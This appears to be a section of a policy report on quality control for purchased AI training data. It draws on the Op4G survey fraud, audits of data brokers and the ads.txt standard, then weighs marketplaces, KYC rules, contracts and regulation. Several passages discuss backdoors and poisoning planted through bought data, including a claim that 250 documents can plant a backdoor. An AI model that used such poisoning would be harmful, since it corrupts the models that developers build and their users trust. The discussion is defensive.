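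Disorganised cheats are easier to catch. *Identifying Fraudulent Responses in a Study Exploring Delivery Options for Pregnancies Impacted* describes an online survey that had been open for seven months when its researchers added a payment on 11 October 2023. Many fake responses arrived between 14 and 16 October, and the team closed the survey as soon as it recognised the fraud. These researchers monitored the responses themselves, whereas Op4G's clients relied on the firm that was organising the cheating.

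### Who noticed?

An insider uncovered the fraud at the market survey firm Op4G, according to Retraction Watch's *Decade-long fraud by market survey firm a 'gut punch' for researchers*. Kristen Tripphahn became the firm's chief operating officer in February 2022 and wrote that she discovered the fraud six months later. By then it had been running for about eight years, and the charges came more than two years after that.

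The hosts of Greenbook's trade podcast *When Good Data Goes Bad* (2025) instead had the impression that buyers noticed the fraud and went to the authorities. They were guessing a few days after the indictment became public, so Retraction Watch's later account is more convincing. Both accounts could be partly true if buyers had also complained.

At least one intermediary acted earlier. Cint runs the world's largest exchange for survey respondents, with more than 300 million people, according to Daily Research News Online's *Chairman Comer Moves to CEO Role at Cint* (2024). According to the podcast hosts, Cint's chief executive said the company had removed Op4G from its supply chain in 2021. That protected Cint's own customers, but Op4G and Slice kept selling elsewhere, and other buyers get no warning when an exchange drops a supplier quietly.

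Cint also lets buyers reject bad answers. It asks buyers to justify their rejections, overturns those it finds inappropriate, and passes the reasons on to suppliers. Suppliers can use this feedback to remove careless respondents, though a dishonest supplier could use it to learn what buyers look for.

Some buyers caught part of the bad data without exposing the scheme. CMB, a research firm and one of more than 60 companies named as victims, says in *Fraud, Trust, and the Future of Research* that its checks removed a significant amount of potentially fraudulent data and that the case affected only a very small part of its total sample. The claim is plausible, though CMB has an obvious interest in reassuring its clients. Filters like these discard suspicious answers one at a time. A buyer who also compared rejection rates between vendors might notice that one vendor's answers kept failing,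 and CMB now plans to keep a quality scorecard for each vendor.

Credentials gave little warning of the fraud. One of the podcast hosts described Op4G as a reputable company with some level of ISO certification. Daily Research News Online's *Eight Charged in US Court with $10m Survey Fraud* (2025) reported that Slice belonged to the Insights Association, an American trade body, which suspended it only after the indictment.

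Clients could also have received Op4G's answers without having heard of the firm. Survey companies often buy respondents from one another to fill an order, so the podcast hosts advised clients to ask whether any of their suppliers had used Op4G. The hosts also worried that companies had trained AI models on the answers to simulate survey respondents. This is possible, but they gave no example of a model trained on the fake data.

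### What happened to the research?

The victims included hospitals and universities, and some of their researchers had to decide what to do with data that might be partly real. The psychologist David Victorson had used Op4G for a study of mindfulness funded by the US National Institutes of Health. An FBI agent told him that not all of Op4G's data were fake, but there was no way to know how badly his dataset was affected. Victorson's team discarded the data and ran the survey again. The numbers changed slightly, but the main findings stayed the same.

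That result is reassuring about mindfulness, but it is worrying for anyone who judges data by results. If fabricated answers can support the same conclusions as real ones, an ablation run might not reveal them either. The ants presumably tried to give ordinary answers, which tend to match what people already expect.

Other researchers could not repeat their work so easily, or chose not to. In June 2026, a cancer journal retracted a 2023 study of social media support for young adults after the study's researchers lost confidence in the data. The JMIR Editorial Office's *Retraction* (2025) had already withdrawn another study with the same lead author, Allison Lazard. An outside contractor had collected that study's data in December 2021. The notice does not name the contractor, but the description fits Op4G. A University of Chicago team had also used Op4G to survey 3,200 people for two studies.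 When Retraction Watch asked, the university said only that it would take any appropriate steps.

### Testing what data brokers say about people

Advertisers buy a different kind of data, which is often easier to test. An "audience" of men aged 25 to 54, for example, is a list of browsers or devices that a data broker thinks belong to such men. The broker usually infers this from the websites people visit, and a researcher can check the inference by finding out their real age and gender.

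*How Effective Is Third-Party Consumer Profiling?* (Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield, 2019) reports three field tests of more than 90 audiences from 19 brokers. The tests compared the brokers' labels with data on the same people from independent sources, such as a survey panel. On average, only about 42% of the people the brokers labelled as men were men. A buyer could have done better by choosing people at random, since about half the population is male.

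Ads reached their intended audience more accurately when an advertising platform's software also decided who should see each one. In campaigns aimed at men aged 25 to 54, about 59% of the ads reached the right group. This was 123% better than random selection, which implies that random selection would have achieved about 26%. When ads targeted a single attribute without such software, the improvement ranged from nothing to 77%.

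An accuracy figure can mislead unless it is compared with guessing. If 80% of people are interested in travel, a broker can sell a random list as "travel enthusiasts" and be right 80% of the time. Someone buying labels for AI training needs the same comparison, because if 90% of the emails in a dataset are harmless, a vendor who labels every email harmless is 90% accurate.

Even a list that beats guessing may not be worth buying. Suppose random ads reach the right person 26% of the time, a list raises this to 35%, and the list adds $1 to the cost of 1,000 ads.

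| Price of 1,000 ads | Cost per 1,000 correct viewers without the list | With the list |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | $7.69 | $8.57 |
| $10 | $38.46 | $31.43 |

The list pays off only for the expensive ads. Neumann and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the audiences they tested.

In *Auditing Offline Data Brokers via Facebook's Advertising Platform*, Venkatadri and colleagues (2019) checked data brokers' records by asking the people described in them. They used targeted ads to show 183 American volunteers what brokers had recorded about them, and the volunteers rated at least 40% of the attributes "not at all accurate". People may misremember or deny unflattering facts about their finances, but this would hardly explain so many errors.

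A later study, *Data Deserts and Black Boxes* (Neumann, Tucker and others, 2024), tested 15 brokers and found that accuracy depended mainly on who was being profiled and hardly at all on which broker supplied the data. Brokers described richer people more accurately, probably because those people spend more time online and own more devices. An advertiser who wanted to reach poorer people would therefore have gained little by switching brokers, and a rating of each broker's average accuracy would not have shown that the data on poorer people was less accurate.

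### Stopping sellers from impersonating publishers

Advertising exchanges sell space on web pages through automated auctions that take a fraction of a second. The seller tells bidders which website the ad will appear on, and for years bidders had no good way to check. Fraudsters could offer space on a worthless page, or a page that only bots visited, and claim that it belonged to a well-known newspaper.

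One ad fraud operation, 3ve, used more than 60,000 seller accounts and made over 3 billion requests a day, according to Crowell & Moring's *Is This the "3ve" of the Digital Ad Fraud Age?*. Google and the security firm White Ops discovered it in early 2017 and reported it to the FBI. That year the Financial Times also searched for fake versions of its own ad space. It found fake display ad space on 10 exchanges and fake video ad space on 15, although it didn't sell video ads through exchange auctions.

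The industry's standards body, the IAB Tech Lab, responded with three connected records.

- ads.txt (2017) is a public file on a publisher's own website. It lists the exchanges that may sell the publisher's ad space, the account number used on each, and whether the account belongs to the publisher or to a reseller.
- sellers.json (2019) is a public file on an exchange's website. It lists the accounts on that exchange and says whether each one belongs to a publisher, an intermediary or a firm that is both. An exchange can keep a seller's name confidential.
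- The supply-chain object (also 2019) travels with each offer. It lists every firm that handles payment for the ad space, in order, and states whether the list is complete.

Suppose a newspaper, the Herald, sells ad space through an exchange called Brightline, which resells some of it on a larger exchange, Northgate. An advertiser on Northgate receives an offer whose supply chain has two entries and checks them as follows.

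| Entry in the offer | The Herald's ads.txt should say | The exchange's sellers.json should say |
|---|---|---|
| Brightline, account 17 | Brightline, 17, direct | Account 17 belongs to the Herald, a publisher |
| Northgate, account 402 | Northgate, 402, reseller | Account 402 belongs to Brightline, an intermediary |

If everything matches, the Herald has authorised both sales. A fraudster with account 955 on Northgate can still claim to be selling the Herald's space, but account 955 isn't in the Herald's file, and the fraudster can't edit the Herald's website. Using account 402 instead wouldn't help much, because Northgate would send the money to Brightline.

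The supply-chain object is the weakest part. Unlike the dataset chains described earlier, its basic form is unsigned, so a dishonest reseller could invent or omit an earlier entry. Northgate knows which account it pays, but it has to trust Brightline about where the ad space came from.

### Did it work?

Ads.txt seems to have made simple impersonation much harder. In a 2018 test, Google, the Guardian's American edition and the consultancy MightyHive bought ad space labelled as the Guardian's. Without the ads.txt check, 72% of the money spent on video ads went to unauthorised sellers, compared with about 1% for display ads. Buying only from authorised sellers avoided the loss. The test covered one publisher and its figures may be unusual, but they suggest the check matters most for expensive ad space.

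*A Longitudinal Analysis of the ads.txt Standard* (Bashir and colleagues, 2019) followed the standard for 15 months. More than 60% of the leading websites that sold ads by auction adopted it, and exchanges and advertisers mostly appeared to respect it. But major exchanges still bought some unauthorised space, and many ads.txt files contained errors. The study did not measure how much impersonation there would have been without the standard, so its total effect is unknown.

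Adoption was probably fast because the file costs almost nothing to publish and the publisher benefits directly. Google's buying tools also began to filter out unauthorised sellers, so a reseller missing from the file lost sales.

Fraudsters then looked for ways to pass the check. In 2020, the verification company Integral Ad Science described 404bot, which invented page addresses on real websites and sold ads on them through resellers that the publishers had listed. Long, neglected ads.txt files made this easier. The company estimated that 404bot affected 1.5 billion video ads and cost advertisers at least $15 million. In *The Inventory Is Dark and Full of Misinformation* (2022), Vekaria and colleagues found misinformation sites sharing seller accounts with unrelated websites, which made it hard for advertisers to tell whose space they were buying.

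Authorised sellers can also give wrong information. For nine months, the newspaper publisher Gannett told advertisers that some ads were on one of its sites when they were on another. An advertiser who thought it was buying space in USA Today could get space in a local paper instead. Outside researchers uncovered this in 2022, and Gannett called it a mistake. An advertiser checking the seller's account would have seen nothing wrong, because Gannett was entitled to sell space on both sites.

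The three records also cannot show that a person saw the ad. A fraudster can set up a website, publish an accurate ads.txt file for it and use bots to load the ads.

### What carries over to training data?

| | How long the fault lasted | Outside truth for testing | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented survey answers | About a decade | Real respondents, but the vendor controlled access to them | An employee of the vendor |
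| Wrong audience labels | Unknown, but brokers sold such data for years before these tests | People's actual age, gender and other attributes | Academic researchers |
| Impersonated publishers | Years before ads.txt, and less commonly since | The publisher knows who sells its space | Publishers, Google and a security firm |

An AI developer can test labels much as Neumann and colleagues tested audiences, although an expert's answer costs more than a record of someone's age. But the audience tests also show that buyers may not check data even when the true answers are available, since nineteen brokers were selling data that a fairly simple comparison could have exposed.

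Undisclosed synthetic data are more like the ants' answers, since both can look right and the lie is about who produced them. Unlike Op4G's clients, an AI developer can ask for logs of the writing process or for supervised work. But one employee with a chatbot could fill a similar order without accomplices. Op4G had to recruit and pay people on several continents, any of whom could have talked, and it still took about eight years for an insider to expose the scheme.

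An equivalent of ads.txt would help with one narrow problem, the unauthorised resale of archives. A publisher could list on its website which brokers may license its articles for AI training, and a developer could check the list before buying. Someone reselling a leaked copy would fail the check, even if the files still had a valid signature. The method wouldn't work for a dissolved startup's archive, because it needs an owner who is still in business and wants to protect its name. It also wouldn't catch an authorised vendor selling a chatbot's answers, because the vendor isn't impersonating a publisher and nobody outside the deal has a reason to complain.

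The survey cheats and ad fraudsters wanted money, so neither case closely resembles poisoning. However, the survey case makes the lack of confirmed backdoors in purchased data less reassuring. Op4G and Slice had at least 64 victims, including Google and several universities, and sold fabricated answers for about a decade before the charges became public.

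## Could a marketplace control quality if buyers can go around it?

The survey exchange Cint reportedly dropped Op4G in 2021, but Op4G went on selling invented survey answers to other buyers for years. A data marketplace would also have limited control over quality, because AI developers get most of their training data without using one. A marketplace could matter more in post-training, where developers buy much of their new expert work from outside firms.

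### How much data passes through an intermediary?

The public record allows only a rough estimate. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under EU law, lists crawled pages, users' conversations, private third-party datasets, the output of models such as GPT-5.6, and work created by vendors as sources of the model's training data. It gives the amount of text as "more than 10 trillion tokens" but doesn't break this down by source. The AI Accountability Lab has found 80 such summaries, and its *GPAI Training Transparency* gives this one a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. Anthropic's *Model Training Notice* also lists crawled pages and purchased datasets, and an archived Anthropic privacy policy adds data from users and crowd workers.

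The chipmaker NVIDIA (2026) gives much more detail about its open model Nemotron 3 Ultra. It trained the model on 226 datasets with 14.8 trillion tokens, about 12 trillion of them in the main pretraining collections. Roughly 80% of those 12 trillion come from Common Crawl, a free web archive, counting text that an AI rewrote or translated from its pages. Another 14% is mostly code from GitHub, and 6% is other synthetic text. NVIDIA also used coding problems from HackerRank, translations from TAUS and command-line tasks from Mercor, but it doesn't give their sizes.

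NVIDIA's list has a column for the AI models used to make each dataset. For four of the five private datasets from third parties, the entry is "Unknown", and for the Mercor tasks it is "Undisclosed - purchased dataset". These entries don't show whether an AI wrote the data.

This table combines these disclosures into a rough estimate.

| Source | Pretraining | Post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Scraped pages and free datasets | Most of the tokens | Often the starting point for synthetic tasks |
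| AI output that the developer generates | At least 11% for NVIDIA | Probably most of the tokens |
| Direct licences | Probably a few percent at most | Probably little |
| Users' conversations | Unknown | Unknown, possibly a lot for popular chatbots |
| Vendors, brokers and exchanges | Probably a few percent at most | A small share of the tokens, but much of the new human work |

Even a very large purchase is small next to a web crawl. Spirit's archive held 600 million emails and chats by the August count. If they average 200 tokens each, they contain 120 billion tokens, or 0.8% of NVIDIA's total. An order of 10,000 accounting tasks with 2,000 tokens each would be about 0.0001% of that total.

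Token count is a poor measure of importance, though, because developers pay far more per token for expert work than for anything else. Mercor alone earned about $560 million from foundation model developers in the first half of 2026.

### What 73 public deals reveal

*A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) lists 73 publicly reported data deals from 2016 to 2025. OpenAI is the buyer in 24 of them. News organisations are the most common sellers, and the other sellers are mainly academic publishers, image libraries and platforms such as Reddit. Only 16 entries include any price, and 15 of those add up to $677.3 million.

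That total is not much more than Mercor's revenue for half a year, but it mixes time periods. For example, it includes five years of News Corp's $250 million deal but only one year of Reddit's $60 million a year. Four of the 73 entries are ongoing lawsuits, and at least one other is only a report of talks.

The list mostly covers direct licences. The closest thing to a marketplace on it is the image library Shutterstock, which sells the work of many photographers and appears in eight entries. Mercor, Scale AI and the big cloud catalogues don't appear as sellers. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that many deals are private and that their list favours large, English-language and American ones. Oala works for the company Brickroad, which hosts the online version of the list, and the paper proposes a new kind of marketplace.

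For quality control, the secret terms matter more than the secret prices. Outsiders usually can't tell whether a contract limits the error rate, entitles the buyer to a refund, or lets the seller deliver the same data to someone else. In at least eight of the deals, even the buyer is unknown, so outsiders couldn't trace a fault in the data to particular models.

Jia and colleagues also argue that a single flat payment gives the people who created the data no financial reason to care about its quality. Only six of the deals mention sharing revenue with them. This is a fair criticism of archive sales, but a vendor hoping for another order has a reason to do good work even without a share of the revenue.

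### Where would the bad data go?

Suppose 3% of the records a developer buys have wrong labels, and 30% of the developer's purchases go through an exchange. If the exchange's checks remove 80% of the errors, the overall rate falls to 3% × (1 − 0.3 × 0.8), or about 2.3%. If the exchange handled 90% of the purchases, the rate would fall to about 0.8%. Checking some purchases doesn't push wrong labels into the others, so an exchange that covers part of the market still helps.

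If a marketplace vets contributors carefully and a rival vendor doesn't, an attacker who wants to poison training data can apply to the rival. Checks on 90% of purchases might therefore stop far fewer than 90% of attacks. The checks would work better if every vendor of post-training data used them, because attackers would then have to fall back on planting text on the web, and most planted text never reaches a training set.

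A vendor selling chatbot output as human work would also avoid the exchange. But if careful vendors moved to the exchange, buyers would have good reason to pay less for data sold elsewhere. Dishonest vendors could then keep their customers only by lowering their prices, and at a low enough price buyers might as well generate the chatbot output themselves.

### Why computing power is easier to supervise

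Governments that want to supervise AI development could monitor the data or the computing power used to train a model. A few companies design the advanced chips needed for large training runs, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) describes computing power as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", meaning that a supplier can notice its use, refuse it to someone and measure it. Data, by contrast, are easy to copy and increasingly easy to synthesise.

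| | Computing power | Purchased data |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | A few chip designers and large cloud firms | Many vendors, publishers and failed companies |
| Copying | Impossible, since each chip can do only so much work | Costs almost nothing |
| Measuring use | The cloud firm already counts chip-hours | The size of a dataset says little about its effect |
| Cutting off a customer | Possible at any time | The buyer may keep a copy, and its model keeps what it learned |
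| Finding faults in the data | Not possible from chip-hours | Possible for some faults, if someone inspects the records |

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) points out that cloud firms bill by chip-hours, which they can easily convert into a number of operations without looking at the customer's data. For example, 10,000 chips that each average 4 × 10^14 operations a second for 30 days perform about 10^25 operations.

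*Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) argues that rules about data will outlast rules based on a model's size, because the idea that the largest models cause most of the risk is out of date. *The Conscience Fallacy* also wants regulation to start with data, noting that a small model can match a larger one if its training data are specific enough. But the paper relies on computing power for enforcement, since a developer needs chips to use data on a large scale.

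Computing power is a poor checkpoint for data quality, because a training run uses just as many chip-hours when the labels are wrong. A threshold that ignores small quantities makes sense for chips, but not for data if 250 documents are enough to plant a backdoor. A cloud firm could still enforce paperwork, for example by refusing to start a very large training run until the developer had filed a signed list of its data suppliers with a regulator. That would cover purchases made outside any exchange, but it would miss developers who own their chips unless they had to file the list too.

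### Know your customer, or know your supplier?

Banks have to verify who their customers are, a duty known as "know your customer" (KYC). Egan and Heim want the US government to apply it to firms that rent out computing power:

1. The government sets a threshold in total operations and updates it as training becomes more efficient.
2. Providers verify customers above the threshold, look for fraud and keep records.
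3. Providers report customers who match a high-risk profile.
4. The government can tell providers to refuse particular customers.

Egan and Heim prefer this to banning Chinese access to American cloud services, partly because a provider can cut off a cloud customer later but nobody can recall an exported chip. The US Commerce Department proposed a similar rule in January 2024, under which cloud firms would have had to identify foreign customers and report certain AI training, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Commerce Department Proposes KYC AI Rules for IaaS* (2024). AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a copy from March 2025, lists it as not yet enacted. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would let the department regulate foreigners' remote access to controlled technology, according to Latham & Watkins.

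*Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* (Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur, 2024) proposes know-your-customer (KYC) rules for data vendors. Vendors would have to identify their buyers, which might keep valuable training data away from dangerous customers but wouldn't catch wrong labels. To control quality, the marketplace would have to identify its vendors, and the vendors would have to identify their contributors.

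One objection to customer checks is that buyers can get around them, for example by generating synthetic data instead of buying data. This matters less for supplier checks, because a developer that generates its own data knows which model produced the data, so no vendor has deceived it.

A more serious objection is the cost of checking poorly paid contributors. If an identity check costs 140 yuan (about $20) and 1,000 students had shared the Chinese order for 100,000 answers described earlier, checking them all would have cost 140,000 yuan, about 3% of what the developer paid. But the students earned only 150,000 to 300,000 yuan in total, and the agents who hired them would have had little reason to spend 140,000 yuan on checks. The developer would probably have to pay for the checks directly or forbid that many layers of subcontracting.

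Identity checks also create a store of sensitive documents that hackers can steal, as the Mercor breach showed. A separate identity service could hold the documents and give vendors only a code for each person, which would let them recognise a contributor whom another vendor had expelled. But an honest worker whose writing was flagged by an AI detector could lose access to the whole industry, so workers would need a way to appeal.

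Sharing a list of expelled firms might also raise antitrust problems, because competitors would in effect be agreeing on whom not to buy from. Egan and Heim ask the US government to explain how cloud firms can share information without breaking antitrust law, and data buyers would need similar guidance.

### Contracts and insurance

A developer can demand some of the same protection in a contract, wherever it buys data. A warranty is a promise that something is true, such as that at most 1% of the answers are wrong, and the buyer can claim compensation if it isn't. An indemnity is a promise to cover certain losses, such as the cost of a copyright lawsuit. An audit right lets the buyer inspect the vendor's records.

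Warranties, audits and indemnities each work best for a different problem. Experts can test a warranty about wrong answers by checking a random sample. An audit could reveal undisclosed AI use if the vendor kept logs of the writing process. An indemnity against other people's claims might help if a backdoor harmed the developer's customers, but it wouldn't pay for retraining the model unless the contract included that cost.

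Vendors also tend to cap their liability, often at the price of the order. If the $680,000 order of accounting tasks turned out to be poisoned and retraining cost $5 million, the developer would have to pay $4.32 million under such a cap. A clause requiring deletion of the data would not undo the training, as Brown points out in *Customer data for AI use* (2026).

An exchange could attract smaller developers by offering a standard contract with strong warranties. A large developer can negotiate its own terms, so it would need another reason to use the exchange.

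Insurance could give developers a reason to buy through an exchange. Suppose one order in 500 causes a $5 million loss, and an exchange's checks halve that risk. Before the insurer's costs and profit, a fair premium would fall from $10,000 to $5,000 per order. The developer would save money if the exchange charged less than $5,000 for its checks. But an insurer would struggle to estimate these numbers, because few faults in purchased data become public.

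### Would the law send buyers to an exchange?

Article 10 is the EU AI Act's main rule on data quality. It applies to high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and not to general-purpose models as such. Developers must have suitable procedures for matters such as the data's origin, labelling and cleaning. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors". Article 15 adds a duty to guard against poisoning where appropriate. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for most high-risk uses.

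Article 10 doesn't specify where developers must get their data, and it sets no maximum error rate. A certificate from an exchange might help a developer show it was careful, but so might the developer's own tests. The rule could therefore increase demand for data checks without bringing much trade to exchanges.

China's rules are more specific. They require developers to use data from lawful sources. TC260-003, a 2024 technical standard for public chatbots and similar services, explains how to test the data. A developer should reject a source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful. People also have to check at least 4,000 random items from the whole training set, and at least 96% must pass. A national standard with similar requirements took effect in November 2025.

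These tests mainly target politically forbidden, violent or discriminatory content. Even if inspectors could recognise every poisoned record, a sample of 4,000 could pass with 160 bad items. But TC260-003 also has a rule for purchased data that addresses the three faults better. The developer needs a valid contract and must not use the data if the seller can't provide commitments and evidence about the data's source, quality and safety. An exchange could collect that evidence once for all its buyers, which would give buyers a practical reason to use the exchange.

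### Reasons to avoid a careful exchange

Some buyers may prefer an intermediary that asks few questions. Z Finance quotes a manager who has long bought data for leading Chinese AI developers and describes data as a grey industry, with "dirty work" on the edge of copyright, privacy and other laws. The manager says outside vendors are useful because they separate the developer from that work.

Whether this protects the developer in court depends on the law and the facts. A contract may shift the cost of a lawsuit to the vendor, but it doesn't necessarily remove the developer's own responsibility. A small vendor also couldn't cover a settlement as large as the $1.4 billion that Jia and colleagues say Meta paid in a single Texas privacy case. That is about twice the total of all the deal prices they could find.

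Developers' wish for legal distance from their data conflicts with quality control. A detailed record of who wrote each file can help a developer trace a poisoned example, but a court could also use it as evidence that the developer knew someone had copied the file illegally. A developer worried about creating that evidence might choose a vendor that keeps poor records. The Chinese standard counters this by making missing records a reason not to use the data.

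Quality may also come second, the manager says, because developers with plenty of money approve large data budgets at the start of the year and advanced chips are hard to buy, so staff see little harm in buying extra data. Personal connections also matter, since according to Z Finance, news of what a developer will need next month goes first to a small circle of familiar suppliers, who can start recruiting experts two weeks before anyone else. An open listing would be fairer, but it would also show competitors what the developer is working on.

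Giving the people who train the models more say over data purchases could help. Z Finance reports that Alibaba has done this with its core researchers. Researchers see the effect of bad data directly, whereas a purchasing department may get credit for spending its budget.

### The risk of relying on one exchange

If most buyers did use one trusted exchange, a mistake there could reach all of them. Suppose 20 developers buy the same faulty dataset. Either each developer checks it separately, or a better-equipped exchange checks it once for everyone.

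| | 20 separate checks | One check by the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that one check finds the wrong labels | 80% | 95% |
| Average number of developers who miss them | 4 | 1 |
| Chance that one check finds a backdoor | 2% | 5% |
| Chance that anyone finds the backdoor | 33% | 5% |

The exchange does better on wrong labels on average, although either all 20 developers miss them or none do. Twenty weak checks are much more likely to catch a backdoor than one slightly stronger check, provided that whoever finds it warns the others. The 33% figure also assumes that the checks are independent. If all 20 developers run the same scanner, they will probably all miss the same backdoor, and the chance of finding it falls towards 2%.

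Developers could have both advantages if they kept checking the data after the exchange had checked it. In this example, the chance of finding the backdoor would rise to about 37%. But each developer would be tempted to save money by trusting the exchange, and if they all did, the extra protection would disappear. The exchange could prevent this by paying a few randomly chosen buyers or outside laboratories to examine each dataset with their own methods.

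An insurer would also worry about 20 claims arriving at once. If each developer lost $5 million, a single bad dataset would cost $100 million, so the insurer might charge more for data that many developers share. That would offset some of the discount for buying checked data.

A hacker who broke into the exchange could alter datasets after they had passed inspection, but signed hashes stored outside the exchange would reveal the change. An independent archive should also hold copies of the exchange's sales records, so that buyers can still trace faults if the exchange goes out of business.
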